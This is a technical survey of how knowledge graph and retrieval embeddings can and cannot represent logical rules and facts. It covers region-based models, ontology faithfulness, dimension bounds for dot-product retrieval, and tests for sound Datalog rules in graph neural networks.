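Step 4 fails when two premises share two variables, because the same point can then be the average of different sets of pairs. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert give a counterexample that applies to "is the same person as" and "is a different person from", which must never overlap. The first relation's region contains (Alice, Alice) and (Bob, Bob), and the second's contains (Alice, Bob) and (Bob, Alice). Let m be the point halfway between Alice and Bob. Both sets of pairs average to (m, m), so if the regions are convex, both contain it. Convex regions therefore can't keep the two relations apart in any number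 of dimensions.

Another drawback is that the construction needs one dimension per object, and for some rule bases convex regions need nearly that many. The construction can also capture unintended rules. If every recorded parent happens to be a mother, the hulls for the two relations coincide, and the embedding captures the rule that all parents are mothers.

### Simpler shapes and the chains they can represent

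The number of parameters needed to describe an arbitrary convex region grows exponentially with the dimension, so practical models use simpler shapes. Most of these models pair one coordinate of the first entity with one of the second and treat the two numbers as a point in a plane. A fact holds if, in every such plane, the point lies inside a simple shape.

BoxE (2020) gives each entity two vectors, a position and a "bump" that shifts the other entity in a fact. Each fact compares the first entity's position with the second's bump, and the first's bump with the second's position. A chain from x through y to z ties x's position to y's bump, and y's bump to z's position. The chain therefore restricts how x's position relates to z's position, but the region for the conclusion restricts how x's position relates to z's bump. Charpenay and Schockaert (2024), in *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and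 Rules with Octagon Embeddings*, show that BoxE can therefore capture a chain rule only in trivial cases, such as when a premise never holds. Every other rule that has such a premise is then also true.

*ExpressivE* (2022) uses parallelograms as its regions and proves that the model can capture a single chain rule "exactly and exclusively", meaning without capturing any positive rule that does not follow from it. However, a realistic knowledge base has many chain rules, and the conclusion of one is often a premise of another. Chaining two parallelograms can give a shape that is not a parallelogram, so even checking whether an ExpressivE embedding captures a given rule takes a lot of computation. Charpenay and Schockaert say it is unclear which sets of chain rules the model can capture.

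Their own model uses octagons with all angles fixed. In each plane, an octagon sets lower and upper limits on x, y, y − x and x + y. Intersecting or chaining two octagons gives another octagon, whose limits can be computed with simple formulas.

The limits on x and y separately are enough to solve the maternal uncle problem. Suppose "has mother" can lead only to numbers between 2 and 3, and "has brother" only to numbers between 0 and 1. Going to the mother and then to her brother ends between 0 and 1, so the region for "has maternal uncle" needs to cover only that range. Going to the brother and then to his mother ends between 2 and 3, which is outside that region.

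The limits on x + y matter for symmetric relations such as marriage. Without them, a model that accepts "Alice is married to Bob" and "Bob is married to Alice" must also accept that Alice is married to herself. She is within the limits for both the first and the second argument, and her difference from herself, 0, lies between Alice minus Bob and Bob minus Alice, which are both within the limits on the difference. On WN18RR, a benchmark of relations between English words, versions without the x + y limits ranked the right answer first less than 2% of the time, and for most relations they ranked the entity itself first. Versions with the limits ranked the right answer first about 40% of the time.

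Octagons can represent any knowledge graph, and they can capture any set of rules of four simple kinds (symmetry, inversion, inclusion and overlap) without capturing others of those kinds. Charpenay and Schockaert prove that octagons can also capture a set of chain rules exactly if no rule in the set, and no rule that follows from the set, uses the same relation twice. The maternal uncle rule meets this condition, but the grandparent rule does not because it uses "parent" twice.

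Their counterexample for the other sets consists of two rules that fit ordinary families:

- A parent of a parent is a grandparent.
- A grandparent of a grandparent is a great-great-grandparent.

Every octagon embedding that captures both rules also captures some chain rule that does not follow from them. The extra rule may be true of real families, but nobody specified it, and it could be false for other relations with the same pattern.

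Long chains cause a related difficulty. Charpenay and Schockaert prove that if x + y varies across a bounded octagon, repeatedly chaining the octagon with itself eventually stops changing the result. If such octagons represent "is a parent of", then from some generation onwards the embedding has the same region for ancestors m and m + 1 generations back, so any rule about the former also applies to the latter.

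Exclusion rules can be impossible to represent exactly even without chains. Suppose no one may own shares in, audit, lend to and advise the same company all at once, but any three of these are allowed. Two rules can define "owns and audits" and "lends and advises" as new relations, and a third can make those two exclude each other. In a model that represents each relation by convex shapes in several planes, they exclude each other only if there is a plane where their shapes do not overlap. The four original shapes then have no common point in that plane. By Helly's theorem, if four convex shapes in a plane have no common point, some three of them have none either, so the model also forbids a combination of three that the rules allow. Charpenay and Schockaert use the theorem to prove that certain consistent rule sets force an unwanted inclusion between two relations. Their proof refuted an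 earlier claim that BoxE could capture any consistent set of symmetry, asymmetry, inversion, inclusion, overlap and exclusion rules.

### Reshuffled regions

Pavlović, Sallinger and Schockaert (2024), in *Differentiable Reasoning about Knowledge Graphs with Region-based Graph Neural Networks*, trace the difficulties with chain rules to the division into separate planes. In their model, RESHUFFLE, a relation is a list of comparisons, each requiring that some coordinate of the first entity be no larger than some coordinate of the second. The two coordinates can be in different positions, which is the reshuffling. Suppose "has mother" means x₁ ≤ y₂ and "has brother" means x₂ ≤ y₃. Going to the mother and then to her brother gives x₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ z₃, so x₁ ≤ z₃ can serve as "has maternal uncle". Going to the brother first gives x₂ ≤ y₃ and y₁ ≤ z₂, which can't be chained because they use different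 coordinates of y, so the model doesn't capture the reversed rule.

Five coordinates are enough for the two family rules that defeat octagons:

| Relation between x and y | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Parent | x₁ ≤ y₂, x₂ ≤ y₃, x₃ ≤ y₄, x₄ ≤ y₅ |
| Grandparent | x₁ ≤ y₃, x₃ ≤ y₅ |
| Great-great-grandparent | x₁ ≤ y₅ |

Two parent steps give both comparisons for Grandparent, and two grandparent steps lead from the first coordinate through the third to the fifth. The only chains that lead from the first coordinate to the fifth are those from which the two rules derive a great-great-grandparent. A chain of parent, grandparent and parent steps, for instance, stops at the second coordinate because no grandparent comparison starts there.

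Pavlović and colleagues prove that such an arrangement exists for every left-regular set of rules. In these sets, each rule has two premises, and the relation in the second premise is never the conclusion of any rule. The rule that an ancestor of a parent of z is an ancestor of z has this form. Their construction fails for rules that require counting. For example, one rule might say that two people belong to the same generation if their parents do. Deriving this for distant cousins means going up some number of steps and down the same number, and a fixed list of comparisons cannot track that number. If only conclusions within a fixed number of inference steps matter, RESHUFFLE can handle any set of chain rules.

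Each coordinate of an entity's vector starts as a random 0 or 1, with many independent copies. The program then goes through the recorded facts repeatedly, raising the second entity's coordinates wherever a comparison requires it, until nothing changes. The resulting model is complete, meaning that it always accepts every fact that follows from the database and the rules. Like a Bloom filter, it can also accept a fact that doesn't follow, but only if the random numbers happen to satisfy that fact's comparisons, and enough copies make this as unlikely as desired.

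It can also fill up like a Bloom filter. When rejecting a false fact depends on a single comparison, and both coordinates still have their random starting values of 0 or 1, each copy rejects the fact a quarter of the time, so the chance that 100 copies all accept it is less than one in a trillion. But if the second coordinate is the largest of ten random values, because nine other entities have passed theirs on to it, it is almost always 1, and reducing the chance of a false acceptance to 1 in 1,000 takes about 14,000 copies. Starting from random decimals instead would reduce that to about 73 copies, because a coordinate then rarely reaches the highest possible value.

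| Model | Shape of a relation | Chain rules |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | Translation | Always captures the reversed rule too |
| BoxE | Boxes, with bumps | Only trivial cases |
| ExpressivE | Parallelograms | Any single rule exactly; unclear for sets |
| Octagons | Octagons with fixed angles | Sets in which no given or derived rule repeats a relation |
| RESHUFFLE | Comparisons between coordinates | Left-regular sets; any set up to a fixed number of steps |

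Newer designs do not necessarily represent chain rules better. In *CORE*, Zeng, Wang and Zhu (2026) place BoxE's positions and bumps on a torus, where a region that leaves on one side comes back on the other. They show how to represent symmetry, inversion, inclusion, overlap and exclusion, but not chain rules. The argument against BoxE also applies to CORE, because CORE too compares positions only with bumps.

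### Ontologies and strong faithfulness

An ontology is a formal description of the categories and relations in some field. Medicine and biology rely on very large ones, such as SNOMED CT for clinical terms. *Ontology Embedding* (Chen, Mashkova and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family ontology, in which every father is both a parent and male, every child has some parent who is a father, and "has parent" implies "is related to". Statements like these can be written in the EL family of description logics, which are popular because exact reasoners handle them quickly. ELH is the EL logic that includes implications between relations.

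A strongly faithful embedding makes true exactly what the ontology entails. In *Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings*, Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães (2023) prove that every ELH ontology has one, even with a single number per entity, as long as regions can have any shape. The proof starts from a canonical model, a collection of individuals in which exactly the entailed statements hold. It contains both named individuals and invented ones, such as a surgeon about whom nothing is true except what follows from being a surgeon. Unless the ontology implies that all surgeons are pilots, this surgeon is not a pilot, so that rule is false in the model. Without such counterexamples, an embedding of only the recorded facts can make accidental rules true. The proof then gives each individual its own stretch of the number line, and a category's region consists of its members' stretches.

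Convex regions on a line are intervals, and intervals cannot represent some consistent sets of facts. Suppose Alice is a surgeon, a pilot and a musician, so the intervals for all three professions contain her. The interval that reaches furthest left and the one that reaches furthest right together cover the third, so everyone in the third profession also belongs to at least one of the other two. Intervals therefore cannot represent an ontology that also includes someone who is only a surgeon, someone who is only a pilot and someone who is only a musician.

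After rewriting the ontology in a standard form, Lacerda and colleagues recover strong faithfulness for convex regions by adding dimensions. They represent each individual as a list of 0s and 1s, with one entry for every name, every category, and every combination of a relation and an individual it could link to. Each list is a corner of a high-dimensional cube. The region for a category is the convex hull of its members' corners. Since no corner of a cube is an average of other corners, the hull contains no individuals outside the category.

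Strong faithfulness has a part about rules and a part about facts. Lacerda and colleagues want a learned embedding to satisfy only the part about rules, because an embedding that accepts only entailed facts cannot predict any missing ones.

Several existing systems misrepresent some rules. Lacerda and colleagues point out that in EmEL, an implication from one relation to another also enforces the reverse, so if "is the mother of" implies "is a parent of", every parent becomes a mother. Three other systems, ELEm, ELBE and Box²EL, can only approximate the statement that nothing has a given relation to members of a given category, so "nobody is married to a child" becomes "nobody is married".

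### What convexity gives and what it costs

The one-dimensional construction with regions of any shape is faithful, but it gives a learning program no basis for generalizing from one individual to another. Each individual has its own stretch of the line, and the neighbouring stretch may belong to someone with entirely different properties. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert find the same problem when they apply an arbitrary function to pairs of vectors before testing whether the results lie in a region. Every knowledge base that a finite set of facts can satisfy then has an embedding, but a new entity shares facts with an old one only if their vectors are identical.

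Convexity rules this out by requiring that anything between two surgeons be a surgeon. A few examples then determine a whole region, which allows learning from limited data and reduces overfitting. Convexity also makes a captured rule easy to verify, since for regions with flat sides linear programming can check whether one lies inside another. But the same requirement forces the point between Alice and Bob to be both the same person as itself and a different person from itself, and it forces the third profession to lie within the other two.

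A convex embedding can satisfy every rule in an ontology while adding others. Bourgaux and colleagues prove that, for ontologies in a standard form, any convex embedding that satisfies the ontology is weakly faithful, meaning that whatever holds in it is compatible with the ontology. In ELH, such an embedding can also be strongly faithful, adding no rules that the ontology doesn't entail, but it need not be. For example, an embedding can satisfy the rule that every surgeon is a doctor by giving both categories the same region, which also makes every doctor a surgeon.

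### Training need not find the embedding that exists

All these theorems establish that a suitable embedding exists, and most of the proofs construct one by hand from a known set of rules. A program, however, has to find one by training. *TransBox* (2024), which represents categories as boxes, proves that a trained embedding satisfies the ontology if the training error for every statement in the ontology is exactly zero. Training usually stops at a small but nonzero error, which the theorem does not cover.

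Soft boundaries widen the gap between the proofs and the trained models. For training, the octagon model replaces each limit with a sigmoid and combines the results from all coordinates into a single score. With exact octagons, one violated limit is enough to reject a fact. On one benchmark, the trained model has 1,000 coordinates with four pairs of limits each, so a violated limit adds at most 1 to one of 4,000 terms. A false conclusion that breaks a single limit can therefore score almost as well as a true one, even if the octagons capture the rules perfectly. Charpenay and Schockaert also question whether BoxE and ExpressivE still define regions after training, since their scores change gradually over the whole space and not only near the boundaries.

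Zeng and colleagues describe another training failure, in which regions tend to grow without limit because a larger region covers more of the known facts. A region that covers the whole space captures every rule that has its relation as the conclusion, but only by accepting every pair. Zeng and colleagues add a penalty on width to prevent this.

The usual benchmarks do not show whether a model has learned rules. In these tests a model ranks candidate answers, and a common score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. In Charpenay and Schockaert's comparison on FB15k-237, a set of facts from the Freebase database, TransE scores 33.2 out of 100, BoxE 33.7, ExpressivE 33.3 and the full octagon model 33.2. TransE cannot distinguish one order of a chain from the other, and BoxE cannot represent chains at all, yet both score about as well as the other two models, which can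 represent ordered chains.

Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues (2026) observe that region-based models rarely exploit convexity during training, even though their regions are convex. The error function is usually not convex, so training can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Adam, the standard training algorithm, also assumes a smooth error function, which many of these models don't have. Their model, *BoxLitE*, makes training a convex optimization problem, in which any local optimum is also the best overall. Every solution must satisfy the ontology's rules, but may fit the facts only approximately.

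Every contradiction-free knowledge base in the language DL-Lite^H provably has a weakly faithful BoxLitE embedding, and there is a method for computing one. The proof covers only this weaker language, which does not allow chain rules or "and" in the condition of a rule. For example, DL-Lite^H can state that every mother is a parent, but not that every woman who is a parent is a mother.

For ordinary training, the most direct evidence comes from Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*. They point out that relative to an ontology a statement can be entailed, contradictory or undetermined. Training usually treats randomly altered facts as false, which pushes undetermined statements, the ones a user hopes to discover, down to the same low scores as impossible ones. They define four increasingly strict tests of a model's scores:

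1. Every entailed statement scores above every contradictory one.
2. No contradictory statement scores as high as any entailed or undetermined one.
3. Entailed statements score above undetermined ones, which score above contradictory ones.
4. The undetermined statements are also in the right order, according to the share of possible situations in which each is true.

The fourth test relies on counting. In one example, the ontology contains only the statement that every A is a B, and there are two individuals. The ontology allows 576 possible situations, and a further statement about A and another category holds in 425 of them, or 0.74 of the total.

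Mashkova and Hoehndorf tested TransE, DistMult, ComplEx, BoxE and three models designed for ontologies (ELEm, EmEL++ and Box²EL) on an ontology of pizzas and a part of the Gene Ontology. None was faithful across all four levels, and good ranking accuracy did not imply faithfulness. Training on contradictions instead of random negatives improved faithfulness but lowered ranking accuracy.

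## Lower limits on the number of dimensions

Training can fail to find a suitable embedding even when one exists. But if the vectors have too few dimensions, no suitable embedding exists, so better training cannot help. For models that score facts by dot products, the table of true and false facts determines the minimum number of dimensions needed.

A dot-product embedding model has one vector for each question, such as "who are Alice's children?", and one for each possible answer. It accepts every answer whose dot product with the question's vector is above a threshold. The facts form a table with a row for each question and a column for each answer, with a 1 for each true fact and a 0 for each false one. Each table has a minimum number of dimensions that the vectors need to reproduce it exactly. With fewer dimensions, the model must accept a false fact or reject a true one, whatever network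 or training data produced its vectors.

### Rank, sign rank and thresholdable rank

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, relate this minimum to several measures of a table:

- The rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which dot products can reproduce the table exactly, with a score of 1 for every true fact and 0 for every false one.
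- The sign rank is the smallest number in which every true fact can score above 0 and every false one below 0.
- The globally thresholdable rank is the smallest number in which some single threshold, not necessarily 0, separates the true facts from the false ones.

The globally thresholdable rank is either equal to the sign rank or one less. Adding one coordinate to every vector can move the threshold to 0. Setting that coordinate to 1 for each answer and to minus the threshold for each question subtracts the threshold from every score.

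With a threshold of 0, a table that includes every possible set of answers needs at least as many dimensions as there are answers. Suppose there are four answers but the vectors have only three dimensions. Some weighted sum of the four answer vectors must then equal zero, with weights that are not all 0, so the dot product of any question's vector with that sum is 0. Now take a question whose correct answers are exactly those with positive weights. Each true answer has a positive weight and a positive score, and each false answer has a negative score and a weight that is negative or 0. The weighted scores would then add up to more than 0, but they must add up to exactly 0, so no vector can represent this question. The same argument applies whenever there are more answers than dimensions.

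### One hundred people on a circle

Many tables need far fewer dimensions. For example, the relation "is the same person as" over 100 people has a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, and two dimensions are enough to represent it. If the people are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 3.6 degrees apart. The dot product of two people's vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so each person scores 1 with themselves and at most about 0.998 with anyone else. A threshold of 0.999 therefore classifies all 10,000 pairs correctly.

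| Measure | Dimensions for 100 people | Dimensions for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Sign rank | 3 | 3 |
| Globally thresholdable rank | 2 | 2 |

The earlier limit of D + 1 objects for a threshold of 0 does not apply here because it assumed one vector per object. In this case, each person has two vectors, one as a question and one as an answer, which differ in the added coordinate.

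The cost of using only two dimensions is a gap of about 0.002 between "same" and "nearest neighbour". If training moves one person's vector 1.1 degrees towards a neighbour, the two score 0.99905 together and the model treats them as one person. With n people, the gap is about 20/n². For 100,000 people it is 0.000000002, but the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1, so a computer using them cannot tell neighbours apart. Extra dimensions widen the gap. For a million people, the options covered so far compare as follows:

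| Vectors | Dimensions | Gap between a person and the most similar other person |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 0.00000000002 |
| Random | 300 | Above 0.5, almost certainly |
| One-hot | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Even with perfect precision, vectors that can tell people apart may be unable to store facts about them. Suppose the 100 people are numbered around the circle, and the program stores the facts that Alice is a parent of person 1 and of person 3 as a sum of products. Persons 1 and 3 each score 1 + 0.992 = 1.992. Person 2, who is between them and is not Alice's child, scores 0.998 + 0.998 = 1.996, so no threshold accepts both children and rejects person 2. Replacing the sum with another matrix for "is a parent of" would not help, because the people whose dot product with a given vector passes a threshold form one unbroken arc. An arc that contains persons 1 and 3 also contains either person 2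 or all the other 97 people.

### Five dimensions for a family register

With a better arrangement, a few dimensions can store any register of biological parents. Mathematicians have known since 1985 that if no question has more than k correct answers, the sign rank is at most 2k + 1, however many possible answers there are. Nobody has more than two biological parents, so k is 2 and five dimensions are enough.

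A curve used by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, shows how this works. Number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give person t the vector [1, t, t², t³, t⁴]. If someone's parents are persons a and b, the score of person t should be

½ − (t − a)²(t − b)²

The score is ½ for the two parents. For anyone else, both squares are at least 1, so the score is at most −½. Multiplying out the brackets gives a polynomial in t whose five coefficients are the question's vector.

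On a computer, this construction needs special arithmetic for a large register. For person 50,000, t⁴ is about 6 × 10¹⁸, and standard 64-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 1,024 apart, although the score must be accurate to within ½. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler et al., 2026) calculates the margin, which is the distance by which every score clears the threshold when all vectors have length 1. For 50,000 people and k = 2, the margin it guarantees in five dimensions is about 7 × 10⁻²¹. With unlimited dimensions, the margin can be at most about 0.35.

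Bangachev and colleagues also prove how many dimensions a good margin requires when every set of k answers belongs to some question. Getting within a constant factor of the best margin requires the number of dimensions to grow in proportion to k·log(n/k), where n is the number of possible answers, and that many is also enough. The requirement therefore depends much more on the number of answers per question than on the size of the database. For small k, going from a million possible answers to a trillion only doubles it.

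### The rank bottleneck in link prediction

Link prediction is the task of finding a knowledge graph's missing facts. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, study models whose last step is a dot product between a question's vector and every entity's vector. Industrial knowledge graphs have 100,000 to a billion entities, but embeddings usually have 100 to 10,000 dimensions. However powerful the network that produces the question's vector, the possible lists of scores lie in a space with no more dimensions than the embeddings. Badreddine and colleagues call this limit a rank bottleneck. For example, if each entity's vector is a single number and three entities are at −2, −0.5 and 3, the question's vector is also a single number, which multiplies all three. The model can rank the entities in that order or in reverse,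 but not in any of the other four orders.

The analysis covers DistMult, ComplEx and the rest of the multiplicative family, as well as most neural models, including those that use a graph network or a language model to encode the question. It does not cover translation models such as TransE, region-based embeddings, or models such as NBFNet, which process the question and the candidate answer together.

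For a particular graph, the minimum number of dimensions is the sign rank of its table, which is NP-hard to compute. Badreddine and colleagues therefore calculate a sufficient number, using a polynomial like the one for parents. The polynomial needs a root wherever the correct answers begin or end along the line of entities, so ordering the entities to put each question's answers into a few blocks lowers this number. In FB15k-237, where one question has 4,364 answers, reordering reduces it from 8,729 to 1,185. For three larger biomedical graphs, the reduced numbers are between 6,051 and 8,471. Fewer dimensions may be enough, so a model with 1,000 dimensions might still be able to avoid mistakes on these graphs.

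Badreddine and colleagues give a lower bound that a computer can calculate, but for a stricter requirement, that all true answers to a question get one score and all false answers a lower one. To meet it, the model needs at least as many dimensions as the table's rank minus 1, which is 99 instead of 2 for the 100 people on the circle. The grandparent calculation in the first section is exact because unrelated people score exactly 0, so this stricter requirement is closer to what multiplying tables needs.

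Badreddine and colleagues avoid the bottleneck without lengthening the vectors by replacing the output layer. An ordinary output layer uses a formula called a softmax to turn scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The new layer computes several vectors from each question, applies a softmax to the scores from each, and takes a weighted average of the probabilities. This average is not a linear function of any one vector, so the bottleneck no longer applies. On FB15k-237, with 200 dimensions and four softmaxes, the table of log-probabilities reached a rank of 14,501 out of a possible 14,541, with only 10% more parameters.

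The new layer improved ranking on the larger graphs, where, according to the analysis, the bottleneck should matter most. With 1,000 dimensions, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank rose by 0.021 to 0.035 on the three biomedical graphs, and by an insignificant 0.002 on FB15k-237. Each training step took 1.7 to 2.75 times as long on the largest graph. More than half of DistMult's gain on one graph came from extra processing of the question rather than from mixing. Its score rose from 0.801 to 0.821 with the added layers and one softmax, and to 0.837 with four softmaxes.

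### The LIMIT experiments

Weller and colleagues study search engines that represent each query and each document by one vector. The first version of their paper relied on sign rank, which for the table of all sets of k documents depends only on k. The current version instead assumes a margin m. If two queries have different correct sets, some document belongs to one set and not the other, so the two queries' scores for it differ by at least 2m. Their vectors must then be at least 2m apart, and only a limited number of vectors that far apart fit on a sphere in D dimensions. It follows that

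D ≥ log(number of sets) / log(1 + 1/m)

For all pairs from 50,000 documents and a margin of 0.1, the lower limit is 9 dimensions. For all sets of 100 documents and a margin of 0.05, it is 236. Both limits are below the 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions of the models that Weller and colleagues tested.

Five dimensions can represent all pairs from any number of documents, but training does not always find such vectors. Weller and colleagues created a vector for every document and every pair of documents, and trained the vectors directly on the correct answers, without any text. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until training could no longer get every pair right. Extrapolating the results suggested a limit of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. These limits reflect what the training method could find. When Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment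 with a different error function, the sigmoid loss, training succeeded in close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents.

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents, each listing things a person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each query has exactly two correct documents, and all correct documents come from a group of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs. According to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a news summary of the results, the best single-vector model found 19% of the correct documents in its top 100 results, and Google's Gemini Embeddings found about 10%. BM25, a decades-old method that matches keywords, found nearly 90%.

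BM25 is in effect a dot product with one dimension per word, so, like a one-hot scheme, it treats synonyms as unrelated. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while a learned embedding's score fell by 39%.

### Geometry or learning

S. Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that five dimensions are enough for LIMIT, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the failures of models with thousands. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) also notes that the theory of Weller and colleagues does not imply that LIMIT's table needs many dimensions. Weller and colleagues' results on further training fit this reading. A model trained on LIMIT's test queries placed over 98% of the correct documents in its top 10 with 32 dimensions,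 while a model trained on similar queries about other items reached at most 2.8%. The vectors had enough dimensions to represent the answers, but training on similar queries did not teach the model where to place vectors for new ones.

How much extra training helps depends on the setup. S and colleagues split LIMIT data at random into training and test sets. Training raised the share of correct documents that appeared in the top 10 from about 1% to about 40%, but lowered the model's score on a standard search benchmark by more than 40%.

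The most direct way to test whether geometry or learning limits retrieval is to keep the document vectors fixed and measure how well the best possible query vector would do. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used the correct answers to search for such vectors on 20 datasets. The vectors they found retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents on nearly all the datasets. Trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50% on new queries and often stayed below 25%. On LIMIT, a version of Qwen3-Embedding-4B with 2,560 dimensions learned the training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for held-out queries.

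Wikum and colleagues also prove that such a gap can be unavoidable for some training methods. They construct a search task that a small network can solve perfectly, but that no method using only averages over the training data can learn without taking exponentially many of them. Under certain conditions, these methods include gradient descent on batches of examples. The task is artificial, and a method that solves equations from individual examples learns it quickly.

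### What the limits leave open

These bounds do not apply to systems that do more than compare two vectors. Multi-vector models keep a vector for each word or word fragment. For each vector in the query, they find the most similar vector in the document, and they add up these highest similarities. Taking the highest similarity is not a linear operation, so the number of dimensions does not limit the rank of the score matrix. After further training, a multi-vector model tested by Wikum and colleagues found 99.8% of the correct documents for held-out LIMIT queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that processes the text itself, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when Weller and colleagues gave it the 46 documents in a single prompt.

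The bounds also apply to models that must classify every fact correctly. A model with too few dimensions can still reject every falsehood if its threshold is high enough, but it will then miss some truths.

A model can have enough dimensions to store the facts but too few to represent the conclusions that follow from them. Suppose a database records who signed each contract and which company it concerns, with one signatory and one company per contract. A rule states that a person has dealings with a company if the person signed a contract that concerns it. Because each question about a contract has a single answer, three dimensions are enough to store either relation, however many contracts there are. But the contracts can link people to companies in any pattern. If there are 20 companies, and for each of the 1,048,576 possible sets of companies some person deals with exactly that set, the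 table of conclusions needs 20 dimensions with a threshold of 0. The number needed can grow without limit as companies are added. A model that scores "has dealings with" as the dot product of a person's vector and a company's vector in ten dimensions must get some conclusions wrong, even if it stores every contract correctly. A program that looks up the contracts and applies the rule gets every conclusion right.

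## Searching trained graph networks for sound rules

Many embedding models learn a separate vector for each entity, so they need more training whenever someone adds an entity. A graph neural network learns only a procedure for computing vectors from the facts it receives, so it also works on databases whose entities were not in its training data. One can therefore ask which Datalog rules a trained network's outputs obey on every possible database, and for some networks a short calculation gives the answer.

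### How a graph network turns facts into new facts

A graph neural network treats a database as a graph. Each entity is a node, and each fact about two entities is a link labelled with its relation. A node's starting vector lists the entity's recorded properties as 0s and 1s, and each position in the vector is a channel. Every layer of the network then replaces each node's vector:

new vector of x = σ(b + A × (old vector of x) + sum over relations c of B_c × (sum of the old vectors of x's neighbours under c))

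Training sets the matrices A and B_c and the vector b, which all nodes share. The function σ is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. After the last layer, each channel stands for a property, and the network predicts that property for every node whose value in the channel reaches a threshold.

Suppose a database records who has been in contact with whom, who has flu and who is vaccinated. A network with one layer gives each person an "at risk" score equal to the number of their contacts who have flu, and its threshold is 0.5. If Alice's only contact is Bob, who has flu, she scores 1 and the network predicts that she is at risk. It seems to follow this rule:

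AtRisk(x) ← Contact(x, y), Flu(y)

The rule is sound for the network only if the network follows it on every possible dataset.

### Testing a single rule

There are infinitely many datasets, but the test for a rule needs only a few tiny ones:

1. Invent a person for each variable, a for x and b for y, and build a dataset that contains only the rule's conditions, Contact(a, b) and Flu(b).
2. Run the network and check whether it predicts AtRisk(a). The score is 1, so it does.
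3. Repeat the test for the case where x and y are the same person, with Contact(a, a) and Flu(a). The score is again 1.

A rule with three variables needs five such datasets, because there are five ways to decide which variables stand for the same person. A rule with four variables needs fifteen.

These few runs are enough to show whether the rule is sound if the network is monotonic, meaning that adding facts never lowers any of its scores. A network that adds up its neighbours' vectors is monotonic if all the weights in A and B_c are non-negative and σ never decreases and never outputs a negative number. Any database, however large, in which some x and y meet the rule's conditions contains one of the test datasets, possibly under different names. The network's scores don't depend on names, so those facts alone produce the same score as in the test. The remaining facts cannot lower that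 score, so a network that passes every test also predicts the rule's conclusion for x and y. Any test dataset on which the network fails is a counterexample to the rule.

When a network counts, a rule's soundness can depend on whether two of its variables refer to the same person. If the score is the number of infected contacts and the threshold is 1.5, the network predicts risk only for people with at least two infected contacts. The rule "x is at risk if y and z are contacts of x and both have flu" passes the test when y and z are different people but fails when they are the same person, because the score is then only 1. The rule becomes sound if it also requires y and z to be different.

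### How a negative weight cancels a conclusion

Suppose training also gives vaccinated contacts a weight of −0.3. The original rule still passes all its tests, but passing them no longer shows that the rule is sound. If Alice has one contact with flu and two vaccinated contacts, her score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5. The network no longer derives the conclusion, although the rule's conditions still hold.

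A stricter rule would not help, since even one that requires ten infected contacts fails once there are also 32 vaccinated ones. Morris and colleagues call a channel unbounded if someone can always lower its value in this way by attaching new entities to a node. In a network with several layers, the new entities may have to affect the node through a chain of intermediate ones. Once enough of them are present, each additional one lowers the node's value by a fixed amount. If the final value can fall below the threshold in this way, no Datalog rule that concludes the property is sound, whatever its conditions.

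A channel is safe if the network computes it using only non-negative weights and other safe channels. Safe channels are monotonic, so the test for a single rule works on them even if other parts of the network have negative weights. Some unsafe channels are monotonic too. For example, if a value can only fall when facts are added, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a value that can only rise. Morris and colleagues identify such channels by tracking, layer by layer, which values can only rise, which can only fall and which never change.

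### The R-GCN results

Morris and colleagues tested a two-layer relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), a type of network that has been a common baseline for predicting missing facts since 2018. To predict relations as well as properties, their network also used a node for each pair of entities that already appeared together in some fact.

The researchers made the rules as easy to learn as they could. They used a framework called LogInfer to add the consequences of known rules to two benchmarks, WN18RR, which covers English words, and FB15k-237, which contains Freebase facts. Some of the rules were hierarchies, in which one relation implies another, and others made a relation symmetric. The network had to tell held-out true facts from false ones made by replacing the relation with a random one. In two of the resulting datasets, most of the true examples followed from simple hierarchy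 rules.

In all of these datasets, every output channel of every trained R-GCN was unbounded, so not one Datalog rule was sound for any of the networks. Morris and colleagues also trained a version in which they set all negative weights to zero after each training step:

| Rules behind the added facts | R-GCN accuracy | Accuracy with non-negative weights | Added rules that are sound with non-negative weights |
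|---|---|---|---|
| Words, hierarchy | 98.9% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Words, symmetry | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Words, hierarchy, more consequences | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98% |
| Freebase, hierarchy | 92.2% | 97.5% | 54% |
| Freebase, symmetry | 94.0% | 98.1% | 91% |
| Freebase, hierarchy, more consequences | 98.9% | 99.7% | 52% |

The R-GCN's high accuracy is consistent with its having no sound rules, because the theorem guarantees that a counterexample exists but doesn't limit its size. If the weight for vaccinated contacts were −0.01, a person with one infected contact would need 51 vaccinated ones before the conclusion disappeared. A test set might contain nobody like that, and the network would then score perfectly. Whether such a failure matters depends on the database, because few people have 51 siblings, but a country in a knowledge graph can easily have 10,000 recorded citizens.

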